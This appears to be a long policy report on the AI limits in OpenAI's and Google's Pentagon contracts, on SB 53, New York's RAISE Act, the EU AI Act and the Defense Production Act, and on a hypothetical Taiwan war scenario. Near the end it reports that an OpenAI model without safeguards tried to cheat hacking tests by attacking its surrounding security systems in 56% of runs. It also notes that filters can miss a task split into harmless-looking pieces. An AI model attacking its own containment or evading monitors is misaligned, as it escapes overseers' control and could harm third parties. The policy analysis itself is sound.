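OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons is weaker in its Pentagon contract than in the company's principles. Its red line prohibits any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Altman's version, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026), requires "human responsibility for the use of force", which a commander could arguably satisfy by launching a weapon that then chooses its own targets. In the contract, the Pentagon promises only that the system won't independently direct such weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

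The Pentagon therefore gives up nothing that existing rules allow. Its main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase the Pentagon has never clearly defined. Michael Horowitz, who ran the office responsible for the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense at the time that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system. A lawyer could argue that human judgment before launch is different from human control afterwards, in which case OpenAI's limit might rarely apply. The limit on high-stakes decisions similarly covers only decisions that already need a person's approval.

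OpenAI says that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stand today, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by rewriting a directive. The published wording only partly supports this. It gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing weapons, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. The missing date could soon matter because on 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update the directive within 90 days, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline.

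OpenAI's agreement originally barred "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, consistent with a list of existing laws and orders, so it mostly restated the law. After critics pointed out that this was vague, OpenAI announced an amendment with a stronger limit on 2 March. The Pentagon now accepts that the contract prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring of US persons, including with personal data it has bought commercially. The restriction on purchased data seems to forbid something the government considers legal, since US agencies have bought phone-location data from brokers without a warrant.

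Altman also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The two new clauses OpenAI published do not include that promise. The Intercept (2026) argued that the company's muddled messaging that week raised further doubts about how willing it was to do what the government wanted.

Google's limits are harder to classify. The reported wording does not tie them to existing law, so in principle they could go further than the law. But "should not" is weaker than "shall not", and the clause does not define "mass" or "appropriate". Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* describes the language as similar to that of the OpenAI and xAI deals. That seems right for the lawful-use term, but Google kept much less control over its filters than OpenAI did.

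### Three places a limit can sit

The simplest way to limit how a customer uses a model is to write the restriction into the contract. It can cover any use, however the model works, but it restrains the customer only if someone notices a breach and acts on it. OpenAI could terminate its agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms, which would stop later misuse but not undo an operation that had already happened. Under a lawful-use contract, the Pentagon's own lawyers also make the first judgement about what is lawful, and a company without clearance to see the operation can hardly dispute their judgement.

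Developers can also enforce limits through refusals trained into the model and classifiers around it. These work even when nobody at the company knows about the request, but they make mistakes. They can block a chemical-defence unit's questions about nerve agents, and they can miss a prohibited task that an officer has split into harmless-looking pieces.

Safety filters are also reliable only if the company has the right to keep them. OpenAI retains "full discretion" over its safety measures and will not supply models without them. Google agreed to "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request", according to 9to5Google. None of the other agreements is known to contain such a duty. There are good reasons for some adjustments, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's trouble with Claude showed. But the reported clause does not limit what the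 government may ask for, and it has no stated exception for filters that guard against biological or chemical weapons. Google may still be able to dispute a particular request, since "assist in adjusting" is not quite a promise to remove any filter the government dislikes.

OpenAI now faces a legal risk that it did not face in February. The D.C. Circuit ruled in September that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude helped justify treating the company as a supply chain risk. OpenAI relies heavily on the same kind of restriction, and the Pentagon could apply the same reasoning to OpenAI if a filter blocked something important. Google is less likely to face such a dispute because it has a duty to adjust its filters.

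OpenAI's third protection is its control over where the model runs. It deploys only in the cloud, so it can run and update classifiers and, it says, independently check that nobody crosses its red lines. Cleared OpenAI engineers and safety researchers also take part. With Claude Gov, by contrast, Anthropic could not see the risk scores or change the model after delivery. Control over deployment is the strongest of OpenAI's protections because it gives the company a way to find out about a breach. But the contract language OpenAI has published contains no clause on cloud deployment, so outsiders can't tell how firmly the Pentagon is bound to it.

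Cloud deployment does not rule out fully autonomous weapons, although OpenAI argues that it does because such weapons need a model running on the device itself. That is true of a missile that has lost contact with its base, but a drone with a working data link could send images to a data centre and receive a target in return. A model in a data centre can also contribute to attacks that people launch. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that Claude helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

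Developers that publish their weights, as Nvidia does with many of its own models, have no such control over downloaded copies.

### A request to analyse bought data

Suppose a security office at a US naval base buys a month of phone-location data from a commercial broker. The data covers 40,000 phones, most belonging to people who live nearby. An analyst asks a model to list the phones that passed the base and were at an anti-war protest, then work out where each owner sleeps. Assume the Pentagon's lawyers consider the purchase and the analysis legal.

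Under OpenAI's original wording, the analyst could reasonably argue that the request was allowed. It has a defined purpose and covers a limited area, so it is arguably not "unconstrained", and anyone could buy the data, so they are arguably not private. The amendment removes most of that argument because the analyst is deliberately tracking people with commercially acquired data. If the office belonged to an intelligence agency, it would need a separate agreement before making the request.

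The clause still has gaps. In American surveillance law, "US persons" generally means citizens and permanent residents, so the clause might not protect a foreign student who went to the protest. Because the ban covers only intentional surveillance, the analyst could also ask only about suspected foreign agents and collect information about Americans incidentally. The words "consistent with applicable laws" also qualify the whole limit, and the Pentagon might take them as a reason to interpret it narrowly.

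OpenAI's classifiers would then have to recognise the request. They might well block it if the analyst mentioned the protest. But if the analyst uploaded a table of device numbers and coordinates and asked which devices appeared in two places, the task would look much like tracking delivery vans. OpenAI's staff could find the pattern later if they could see enough of the traffic on a classified network, and the company could complain or end the contract.

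Google's agreement restricts the analyst less. The surveillance clause doesn't mention purchased data, and the analyst could argue that tracking 40,000 phones around one base is not "mass" surveillance. The human-oversight wording can be read as applying to surveillance as well as weapons, so the analyst could also point out that a person is reading the results. Google's public statement has the same ambiguity. If Gemini refused anyway, the office could ask the Pentagon to have Google adjust the filter. Google could object but could not veto a lawful use.

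The request would probably fail under OpenAI's agreement if the analyst was open about it and would probably succeed under Google's, though a careful analyst might succeed under both.

### Employees object, and Google goes ahead

The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that more than 560 Google employees published an open letter urging Pichai, the company's chief executive, to refuse this kind of classified work. The letter came out hours before news of the agreement broke. The number of signatories later passed 600, many of them from Google DeepMind.

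Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google, wrote on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent the company's agreement with the Pentagon. According to Fortune (2026), he complained that Google had accepted that it couldn't veto uses, had committed to modifying its filters, and had obtained only "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". The reported text largely supports his complaint, though "no legal restrictions" may be slightly too strong, because a court could give some effect to a clause that the parties "agree" on.

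Google replied that it was proud to be part of a broad group of companies supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). It said it remained committed to the consensus that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The reply did not address Turner's objection that Google had no means to enforce that commitment.

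In 2018 a protest by thousands of employees led Google to leave Project Maven. The smaller protest of 2026 led to no publicly visible change in the agreement. In February, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. Such reviews can evidently still lead Google to refuse a project, but a general licence for lawful uses leaves it fewer projects to review.

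Critics had more effect on OpenAI, which amended its contract within three days of announcing it. OpenAI had not previously admitted that the first version was inadequate, and it presented the new language as making its principles "as clear as possible".

### What the public cannot see

Neither the Pentagon nor any of the developers has released a complete agreement. OpenAI published passages it selected, and Google's terms became known through leaks. The terms for xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Reflection are mostly unknown, including whether those companies can see how the military uses their models. It is also unknown whether the government has asked Google to change a filter, whether OpenAI has ever blocked a military request, or what happens if a company and the Pentagon disagree about whether a use is lawful.

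These gaps make comparisons uncertain. xAI may have negotiated limits it has not mentioned, and OpenAI may have accepted conditions that weaken the ones it has published. OpenAI's claim that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one, including Anthropic's, is hard to test. The claim looks right about technical controls but wrong about the contract text, since Anthropic's two prohibitions applied regardless of what the law required.

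### The defence bill for 2027

Congress could settle some of these questions for every supplier at once, usually through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, but it had not done so by late October. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a House-passed bill with a Senate committee's draft on 15 October. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to include limits.

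The Senate Armed Services Committee approved the stronger draft in June by 18 votes to 9. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the standard of appropriate human judgment into law and add specific requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop an autonomous weapon, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and ban the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from helping to choose nuclear targets.

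The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and was not trying to keep it out of weapons. The office that would have to test these systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. An amendment by Senator Mark Kelly would largely prevent the Pentagon from using the President's order to remove people from decisions to kill. Horowitz trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons but thinks Congress could still make a difference by writing the human role in those decisions into law.

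The House bill does much less. It passed on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The House Armed Services Committee draft included sections on deploying AI models rapidly and on updating the policy for autonomous systems. ARI, an advocacy group that favours the Senate's approach, says the draft did not strengthen the requirements for human control. Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version the week before because of the war with Iran, so the AI provisions could fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

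If the Senate's language became law, it would change what the agreements allow without anyone renegotiating them. Any use Congress banned would fall outside the terms that Google and xAI accepted, because it would no longer be lawful. OpenAI's limit on weapons would cover more cases because it depends on what the law requires. The best argument for leaving the rules to Congress is that one statute would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from.

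The draft would do less about surveillance. NOTUS reports that it would bar the military from using AI to track "constitutionally protected groups or individuals" in the United States, which might cover the protesters in the example. But the Arms Control Association finds the draft's protections less specific than those in competing Democratic bills. *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a summary of one such bill from Senator Slotkin's office, lists domestic mass surveillance among three uses the bill would prohibit outright. Without a clear rule on bought data, the naval base's analyst could still turn to any supplier whose contract allows any lawful use.

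## What the law requires of safety policies, and its national-security exemptions

Congress has not settled how much control developers keep over military use of their models, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of the developers' voluntary safety policies into legal duties. In California, a company can now be fined for breaking its own safety framework. Companies still decide most of what their frameworks promise, and all three sets of rules make some exceptions for defence work. By contrast, a 1950 federal law lets a president order companies to supply the government.

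### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law's text, archived in the AGORA policy database as *California SB 53* (2025), places its main duties on companies that earned more than $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of unreleased model weights, and risks from models the company uses internally.

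The law does not prescribe what a company must promise on any of these topics. A framework with very high thresholds would comply, and so would one that let the company relax its safeguards whenever a rival did. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) credits the law with holding developers to their own commitments but objects that it otherwise provides little more than transparency. Making those commitments binding is still a change, since a company that ignored its framework previously risked mainly its reputation. It also gives companies a reason to be vague, because a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards is harder to break, and harder to prove broken, than a promise to stop 95% of dangerous requests.

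Only California's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold and trivial for the largest developers. The law does not specify how to count violations, so the total could be much higher if each release that breached a framework counted separately.

The attorney general's harder task may be finding out about a breach. SB 53 helps by protecting employees who assess or manage safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general or federal authorities. This protection could matter most when a developer loosens its standards without any public sign, for example if OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group gave more weight to rivals' deployments when judging whether safeguards are sufficient.

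### How fast a company may rewrite its framework

SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The company does not have to give advance notice or get approval, and the law sets no standard that the justification must meet. A company could therefore change its framework, release a model under the new version the next day, and explain the change to the public four weeks later.

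SB 53 requires a company to publish a report with each new model summarising the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, so a change to the framework that the company hadn't yet published would leave some trace in that report. The attorney general could also argue that the company had to follow the old text until it published the new one, though the statute doesn't settle this. A false explanation of the change could be a separate violation, since SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Anthropic's policy is stricter than the law because it requires publication by the day a change takes effect.

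### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model does so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

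The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that people can already get in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". The risk from dangerous instructions therefore doesn't count if a textbook contains them, but it does if the only other source is a rival's chatbot. This means a company can't use a competitor's release to argue that its own model poses no catastrophic risk, as Meta's 2025 definition of a critical model might have allowed. The company can still decide, under its own framework, that the competitor's release justifies weaker safeguards.

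The definition also excludes risks from "Lawful activity of the federal government". Lawmakers added this exemption by amendment, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

An army laboratory that develops vaccines might ask for a model without the classifiers that block questions about dangerous pathogens, even though the developer's framework requires those classifiers for every release. Giving the laboratory the model would be a deployment, because the law defines deployment to include supply to any third party. But the danger from the laboratory's own lawful research is not a catastrophic risk under the law, so the attorney general would struggle to show that the developer was legally required to manage it. The danger that a thief copies the unprotected model, or that an employee uses it to plan an attack, should still count, because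 neither is a lawful government activity.

Under section 5, SB 53 does not apply wherever it "strictly conflicts" with a frontier developer's contract with a federal body. If a contract required a model without the classifiers that the developer's framework calls for, the developer could not honour both, and the contract would prevail. The developer and the agency can thus create an exemption by agreeing to conflicting terms. They need not find that national security requires it or tell California.

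The word "strictly" limits this exemption. OpenAI's published agreement with the Pentagon leaves the company full discretion over its safeguards, so it can honor both the agreement and its framework. Google reportedly agreed to help adjust its filters at the government's request. If the Pentagon asked Google to remove a filter that its framework required, the conflict might release Google from the state law. In that case, giving the Pentagon more control over safeguards would reduce a developer's obligations under California law.

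SB 53 also lets companies redact their published documents to protect US national security. Companies must describe and justify each redaction as far as the security concern permits, and keep the full text for five years.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), copies much of California's law, including the duty to follow a published framework, the 30-day deadline for publishing and justifying changes to it, and the exclusion of lawful federal activity from the definition of catastrophic risk.

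The penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut these maximums from $10 million and $30 million.

New York's RAISE Act does not include California's exception for federal contracts. A developer that supplied the army laboratory could still rely on the exclusion for lawful federal activity. If that failed, it would have to persuade a court that the US Constitution or a federal statute overrides New York's law. The Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so a government version built in California and run elsewhere might fall outside it.

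An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and may write rules that add reporting requirements. The statute mentions the possibility of requiring companies to send the office their frameworks. Such a rule could reveal an overnight rewrite of a framework sooner, but the power to demand reports probably wouldn't let the office reject the new text.

### OpenAI's separate framework for regulators

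OpenAI's competitor clause is in its Preparedness Framework, but the company wrote a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, to comply with these laws. OpenAI designates the newer document as its "Frontier AI Framework" under California's law, and it also serves as the public summary of the safety framework that the EU's Code of Practice calls for. OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic made a similar division in December 2025, when it published a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

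California will therefore mainly enforce OpenAI's Governance Framework, which has no clause on rivals. Lowering safeguards under section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework would break the Governance Framework only if the remaining risk exceeded "acceptable levels", which OpenAI does not quantify. The Governance Framework also omits the Preparedness Framework's rule about halting development of a Critical model, so OpenAI could delete that rule without changing the text it has designated for California.

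The two documents are not fully separate. The Governance Framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details on who approves deployments, and OpenAI describes the two as together setting out its practices, so the attorney general could argue that some of the older commitments are binding too. The ban on misleading statements also covers anything OpenAI says about how it manages catastrophic risk, so the company would risk liability if it claimed to follow the Preparedness Framework while quietly ignoring it.

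The legal document, the Governance Framework, is stricter in one respect, because it uses California's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Preparedness Framework's threshold is far higher, at thousands of victims or hundreds of billions of dollars. If OpenAI loosened its requirements in a way that made attacks with 100 victims more likely, the change could pass the competitor clause's test and still raise a risk that the law requires OpenAI to manage.

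There is a reasonable case for having two documents. Companies would promise less if every ambitious promise could lead to a penalty, and a separate voluntary policy lets them promise more than the law requires. However, the stronger promises remain the easiest to withdraw.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could begin fining these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million,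 whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

The Code lets companies consider other models on the market, but for narrower purposes than OpenAI's competitor clause does. When a company gathers information about systemic risks, it may study what rivals' models can do. OpenAI lists "market analyses" and insights from other deployed models among its sources for this. A company can also do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. OpenAI, for example, will not consider it necessary to update its report on a model that meets that test.

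The reference model must be safe, so a careless rival's product would not qualify. The company must also know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards, which it will for its own earlier models but rarely for a competitor's. A company that lowered its safeguards to stay just above a weak rival could not rely on this comparison, and would still have to justify to the EU's AI Office why the remaining risk was acceptable. However, the company writes the criteria for acceptable risk, so it could try to include a comparison with rivals in them.

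The Code also gives signatories less time to change a framework without disclosing it. They must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of an updated framework within five business days of confirming the update. The public may have to wait longer. OpenAI, for example, allows itself 30 days to publish material updates to its Governance Framework.

The Act's military exemption covers AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. An army's targeting assistant is outside the Act, but if the police later used the same system in criminal investigations, the Act would apply to that use. The exemption refers to AI systems, while the Code's duties apply to the underlying models, so a developer that sells one model to both hospitals and armies must still meet its duties for that model. A version made only for a European defence ministry is harder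 to classify, and a version that runs only on the Pentagon's networks would probably never reach the EU market.

### What the Defense Production Act lets a president order

Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic in February 2026 included a threat to use the Defense Production Act. He chose the supply chain designation instead, so no court has had to decide whether the Act would have let him compel the company to provide Claude without restrictions.

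Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that Congress renewed only three of its seven original titles in 1953. Title I lets the president demand priority for defence orders. Title III covers financial support for production, and Title VII contains general provisions, including a power to collect information from companies. President Biden used that power in a 2023 order that made AI developers report on their most powerful models, which President Trump revoked in 2025. The power to requisition property lapsed in 1953, so a president could not simply use the Act to seize Claude's weights.

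Under Title I, the president can require any company he finds capable of the work to accept a contract he considers necessary for national defence and to perform it ahead of other orders. He can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he thinks appropriate. A company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime, but the maximum penalties are only a $10,000 fine and one year in prison.

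The president's position is strongest if he wants Claude as Anthropic already sells it. If computing power were scarce during a war, he could probably make Anthropic serve the Pentagon before its commercial customers.

An order to supply the same model without Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons would be more doubtful. The government could point out that the product would not change, because the two limits exist only in the contract. It could also rely on the president's power to set conditions. Anthropic could answer that the Act lets the government have its orders filled first but does not let it rewrite the terms of sale. The Commerce Department's regulations help Anthropic, since they allow a supplier to reject a priority order if the buyer refuses the supplier's regularly established terms, and Anthropic had applied the two limits to the Pentagon for two years.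 But the regulations also let the Commerce Department direct otherwise, so the administration could override this protection.

The government would have the most difficulty defending an order to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused certain requests. The same regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and a model with different values is arguably a new product. The government could reply that Anthropic can plainly train one, and that in 2020 President Trump used the Act to make General Motors, a car maker, accept orders for ventilators. Anthropic could also claim that the order violated the First Amendment by forcing it to express views it rejects, though it is unclear how courts would treat the argument that training a model is speech.

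The Act also excludes employment contracts, so the president could not use it to make particular engineers do the work. An order to train a new model would be hard to reconcile with the government's argument in court that Anthropic might secretly build harmful behaviour into one.

The Defense Production Act shields companies from damages and penalties for acts that result from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), this protection is in one of the few sections that do not expire. California therefore probably could not fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework to comply with the president's orders.

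### The Act's expiry on 11 December

Most of the president's powers under the Act will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews them. Congress had already moved the date from January to September, then extended it to December in a stopgap funding act (Congressional Record, 2026) that became law on 2 September (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). A separate bill would renew the Act for five years (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*).

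Cohen (2026) reported in *BGOV Budget* on 7 December that negotiators had still not agreed on a new funding bill, though a congressman expected the funding and defence policy bills to appear that day. Congress has used both kinds of bill to extend the Act in the past year, so another extension is likely, but the Act could lapse briefly first. It last lapsed in October and November 2025.

A lapse would weaken a threat like Hegseth's but not remove it. *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, an analysis by the law firm Haynes Boone, explains that agencies cannot issue new priority contracts during a lapse or add a priority rating to an existing contract. They can arguably still place new orders under framework contracts that already have a rating. A company whose Pentagon contract had no rating would therefore be safe from such an order until Congress renewed the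 Act.

### Has Washington overridden the state laws?

As of early December 2026, no federal law or order has overridden SB 53 or the RAISE Act. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to override one.

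Congress has not passed a law on AI developers' safety policies. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state AI laws for three years. A safety group thought their draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by September. On 7 December, Smith (2026) wrote in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the midterm elections would not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

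Congress could make developers' promises voluntary again by overriding state law. If it suspended both state laws for three years without replacing them, an American developer that ignored its own safety framework would face fines mainly in Europe. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

The table applies each law to three things a developer might want to do.

| Law | Would it stop a developer using its competitor clause? | Would it stop a developer supplying the military without safeguards? | Would it stop a developer rewriting its policy overnight? |
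|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, if the published framework allows it | Mostly not: lawful federal activity is excluded, and a conflicting federal contract prevails | No, but the developer must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | No, if the published framework allows it | Mostly not: lawful federal activity is excluded, but there is no exception for federal contracts | No, but the same 30-day rule applies, and the state could add reporting rules |
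| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Possibly, if the developer can't justify the remaining risk as acceptable | No, if the system is exclusively for defence or national security | No, but a signatory must send the new text to the AI Office within five business days |
| Defense Production Act, until 11 December 2026 unless renewed | No | No, and a president might use it to order the supply | No |

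## What each policy would permit in a war over Taiwan

The law lets frontier developers set most of their own limits, so which safeguards survived a major war would depend heavily on what the companies' policies allow. The scenario below is hypothetical, not a forecast, and tests the policies in force in early December 2026.

In this scenario, the United States and China are at war over Taiwan. American intelligence learns that a Chinese developer has put a model on the Chinese armed forces' own network. The model is about as good at hacking as OpenAI's Astra, and it has no refusals, classifiers or monitoring. Officials brief a few people with security clearances at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Pentagon then asks for a model that won't refuse offensive cyber work. It also wants each company's newest model in service by Friday, three weeks before testing finishes. Finally, the companies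 consider rewriting their safety frameworks. The scenario assumes that the Pentagon has lifted its current exclusion of Anthropic from its work.

### Secret intelligence about a Chinese rival

The briefing seems to meet the trigger in OpenAI's competitor clause, which covers any model developed by another frontier developer, whether or not the public can use it. OpenAI could then lower its cybersecurity safeguards if it met the clause's conditions, but secrecy makes several of them hard to meet.

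OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the Chinese model is as capable as the report claims and lacks comparable safeguards, but it has no way to test the model. Its cleared staff could read the intelligence, but they would see only what officials chose to show them, and those officials work for a government that wants fewer restrictions. The best evidence would probably be intercepted messages or stolen files, which agencies guard most closely. The framework doesn't specify whether a second-hand report is enough.

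The duty to acknowledge the change publicly is even harder to reconcile with secrecy. OpenAI would not have to name the rival, but the clause has only one trigger. Even a one-sentence acknowledgement that OpenAI had adjusted its cybersecurity safeguards under the clause would reveal that it had confirmed the existence of a powerful hacking model with weak protections. If no public model fitted that description, Chinese counter-intelligence would start looking for a leak, so the government would probably forbid the acknowledgement. OpenAI is allowed to redact the test results and safeguard details that it publishes with major releases, but the clause has no such exception for the acknowledgement. To obey both the government and its own framework, OpenAI would have to leave its safeguards unchanged.

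OpenAI must also stay more protective than the rival and share information to validate that claim. Almost any safeguard is more protective than none, so the first requirement would constrain OpenAI very little. The information is partly classified, and the framework does not specify who should receive it. OpenAI could share it only with cleared officials and argue that it had complied. Competitors and the public would then be unable to check the claim, so sharing the information would do little to prevent a race to the bottom, the condition's stated purpose.

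Even without the secrecy, OpenAI would struggle to show that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Only Chinese forces can use the Chinese model, so a criminal whom OpenAI blocks can't switch to it. Of the 600 attackers who approached the careful developer in the earlier example, 30 succeed if the developer stops 95% of them, and 240 succeed if it stops 60%. Making Astra easier for criminals to misuse also would not protect American networks from the Chinese model.

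OpenAI could also take the Chinese model into account without using the clause, and would then have no adjustment to acknowledge. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers other companies' deployments and "any public evidence" of how those companies protect their models. An intelligence report isn't public evidence, so on a strict reading the group should ignore anything in it about safeguards. But the group may take advice from outside experts about the risks, and an intelligence officer could be one of them.

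The briefing would barely affect Anthropic's duties. Anthropic's policy can require it to delay a model if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor near the frontier can show that catastrophic risk is under control. The secret model rules out both. Neither condition would be met without the briefing either, because Anthropic can't have clear evidence that it is ahead of a developer that hides its work, or strong evidence that such a developer is careful. This would be true even if the Chinese company had excellent safeguards but kept them secret. One secretive developer that might be near the frontier is therefore enough to keep Anthropic's strictest duties from applying, even in peacetime.

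The briefing would not entitle Anthropic to weaken its existing protections, however. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. It could cite the Chinese model as a reason to go ahead with a risky model of its own, but it would have to make that argument in a Risk Report. Secrecy would weaken every check on that report, because Anthropic could redact the public version, and outside reviewers and members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust would need clearances to read the main evidence.

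Anthropic promises to give the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. If the report included the intelligence, Anthropic could not lawfully do so unless that many employees were cleared to see it. It would probably leave the intelligence out, and the report would have to justify the decision without it.

Google DeepMind's framework gives the least room to react. It lets Google consider rivals' models when deciding whether a release has adequate safeguards or how well to protect a model's weights, but only if those models are public. Google has no duty to disclose these comparisons, so outsiders would not know if it had taken the briefing into account anyway.

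If the Chinese developer instead published the model's weights, OpenAI could download the model, test it within days and discuss the results openly. Attackers blocked by OpenAI's safeguards could switch to that model, so strict safeguards would prevent less harm. Google could also cite the model under its own framework. Anthropic would still have no duty to delay.

### A model that does not refuse offensive cyber work

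The companies' usage terms for the military determine whether it may use their models to break into Chinese networks, and none of the three seems to forbid it. OpenAI declines to distinguish offensive from defensive operations. Google accepted any lawful government purpose. Anthropic allowed offensive cyber operations before its exclusion, and its two remaining limits would apply only if the hacking became part of mass surveillance of Americans or of lethal autonomous warfare.

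Safety frameworks determine whether a company may supply a version of its model without refusals, and OpenAI's decision depends largely on how much it trusts the customer. OpenAI already sells something close to what the Pentagon wants. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two tiers of access for approved security professionals. Daybreak Blue removes the classifiers that screen requests, and Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less often.

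OpenAI measured how often its models carried out advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. Removing the filters through Daybreak Blue raised that only to 2.0%, because OpenAI had trained the refusals into the model itself. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. The Pentagon would therefore need a differently trained model, which could take time unless a company already had one. OpenAI announced a newer cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November 2026.

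OpenAI controls access to these models through identity checks, monitoring, legal attestations and limits on approved uses. When it offered an earlier cyber model in April, government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). A military hacking unit would easily pass an identity check, but its work fits the approved uses less well. Daybreak is for authorised security work, which normally requires the system owner's consent, and a unit attacking the Chinese navy's systems would not have it. OpenAI could permit this work by writing special terms, since its Preparedness Framework lists "bespoke usage policies" for trusted customers among its possible safeguards.

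The framework treats a malicious user and a misaligned model as separate routes to harm, so trusting the customer is not enough. Vetting can show that military officers are unlikely to use the model to steal from banks, but it can't show that the model will attack only the targets they choose. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment, where it could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests. Astra never did. In a war, a model that behaved like Sol might break into a Chinese naval supply system and then move into the networks of a hospital or a neutral country's port.

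OpenAI would therefore still need safeguards against the model's own conduct. If the model reached the Critical threshold, as Astra did, OpenAI would need them during development as well as after release. Astra's commercial release includes a monitor that interrupts activity that looks unauthorised. If a customer is running Astra through the API, the interface that lets other software use the model, an interruption stops the task. A commander who had asked for no refusals would probably object to that too, but vetting the commander does not reduce the risk of the model taking unauthorised actions.

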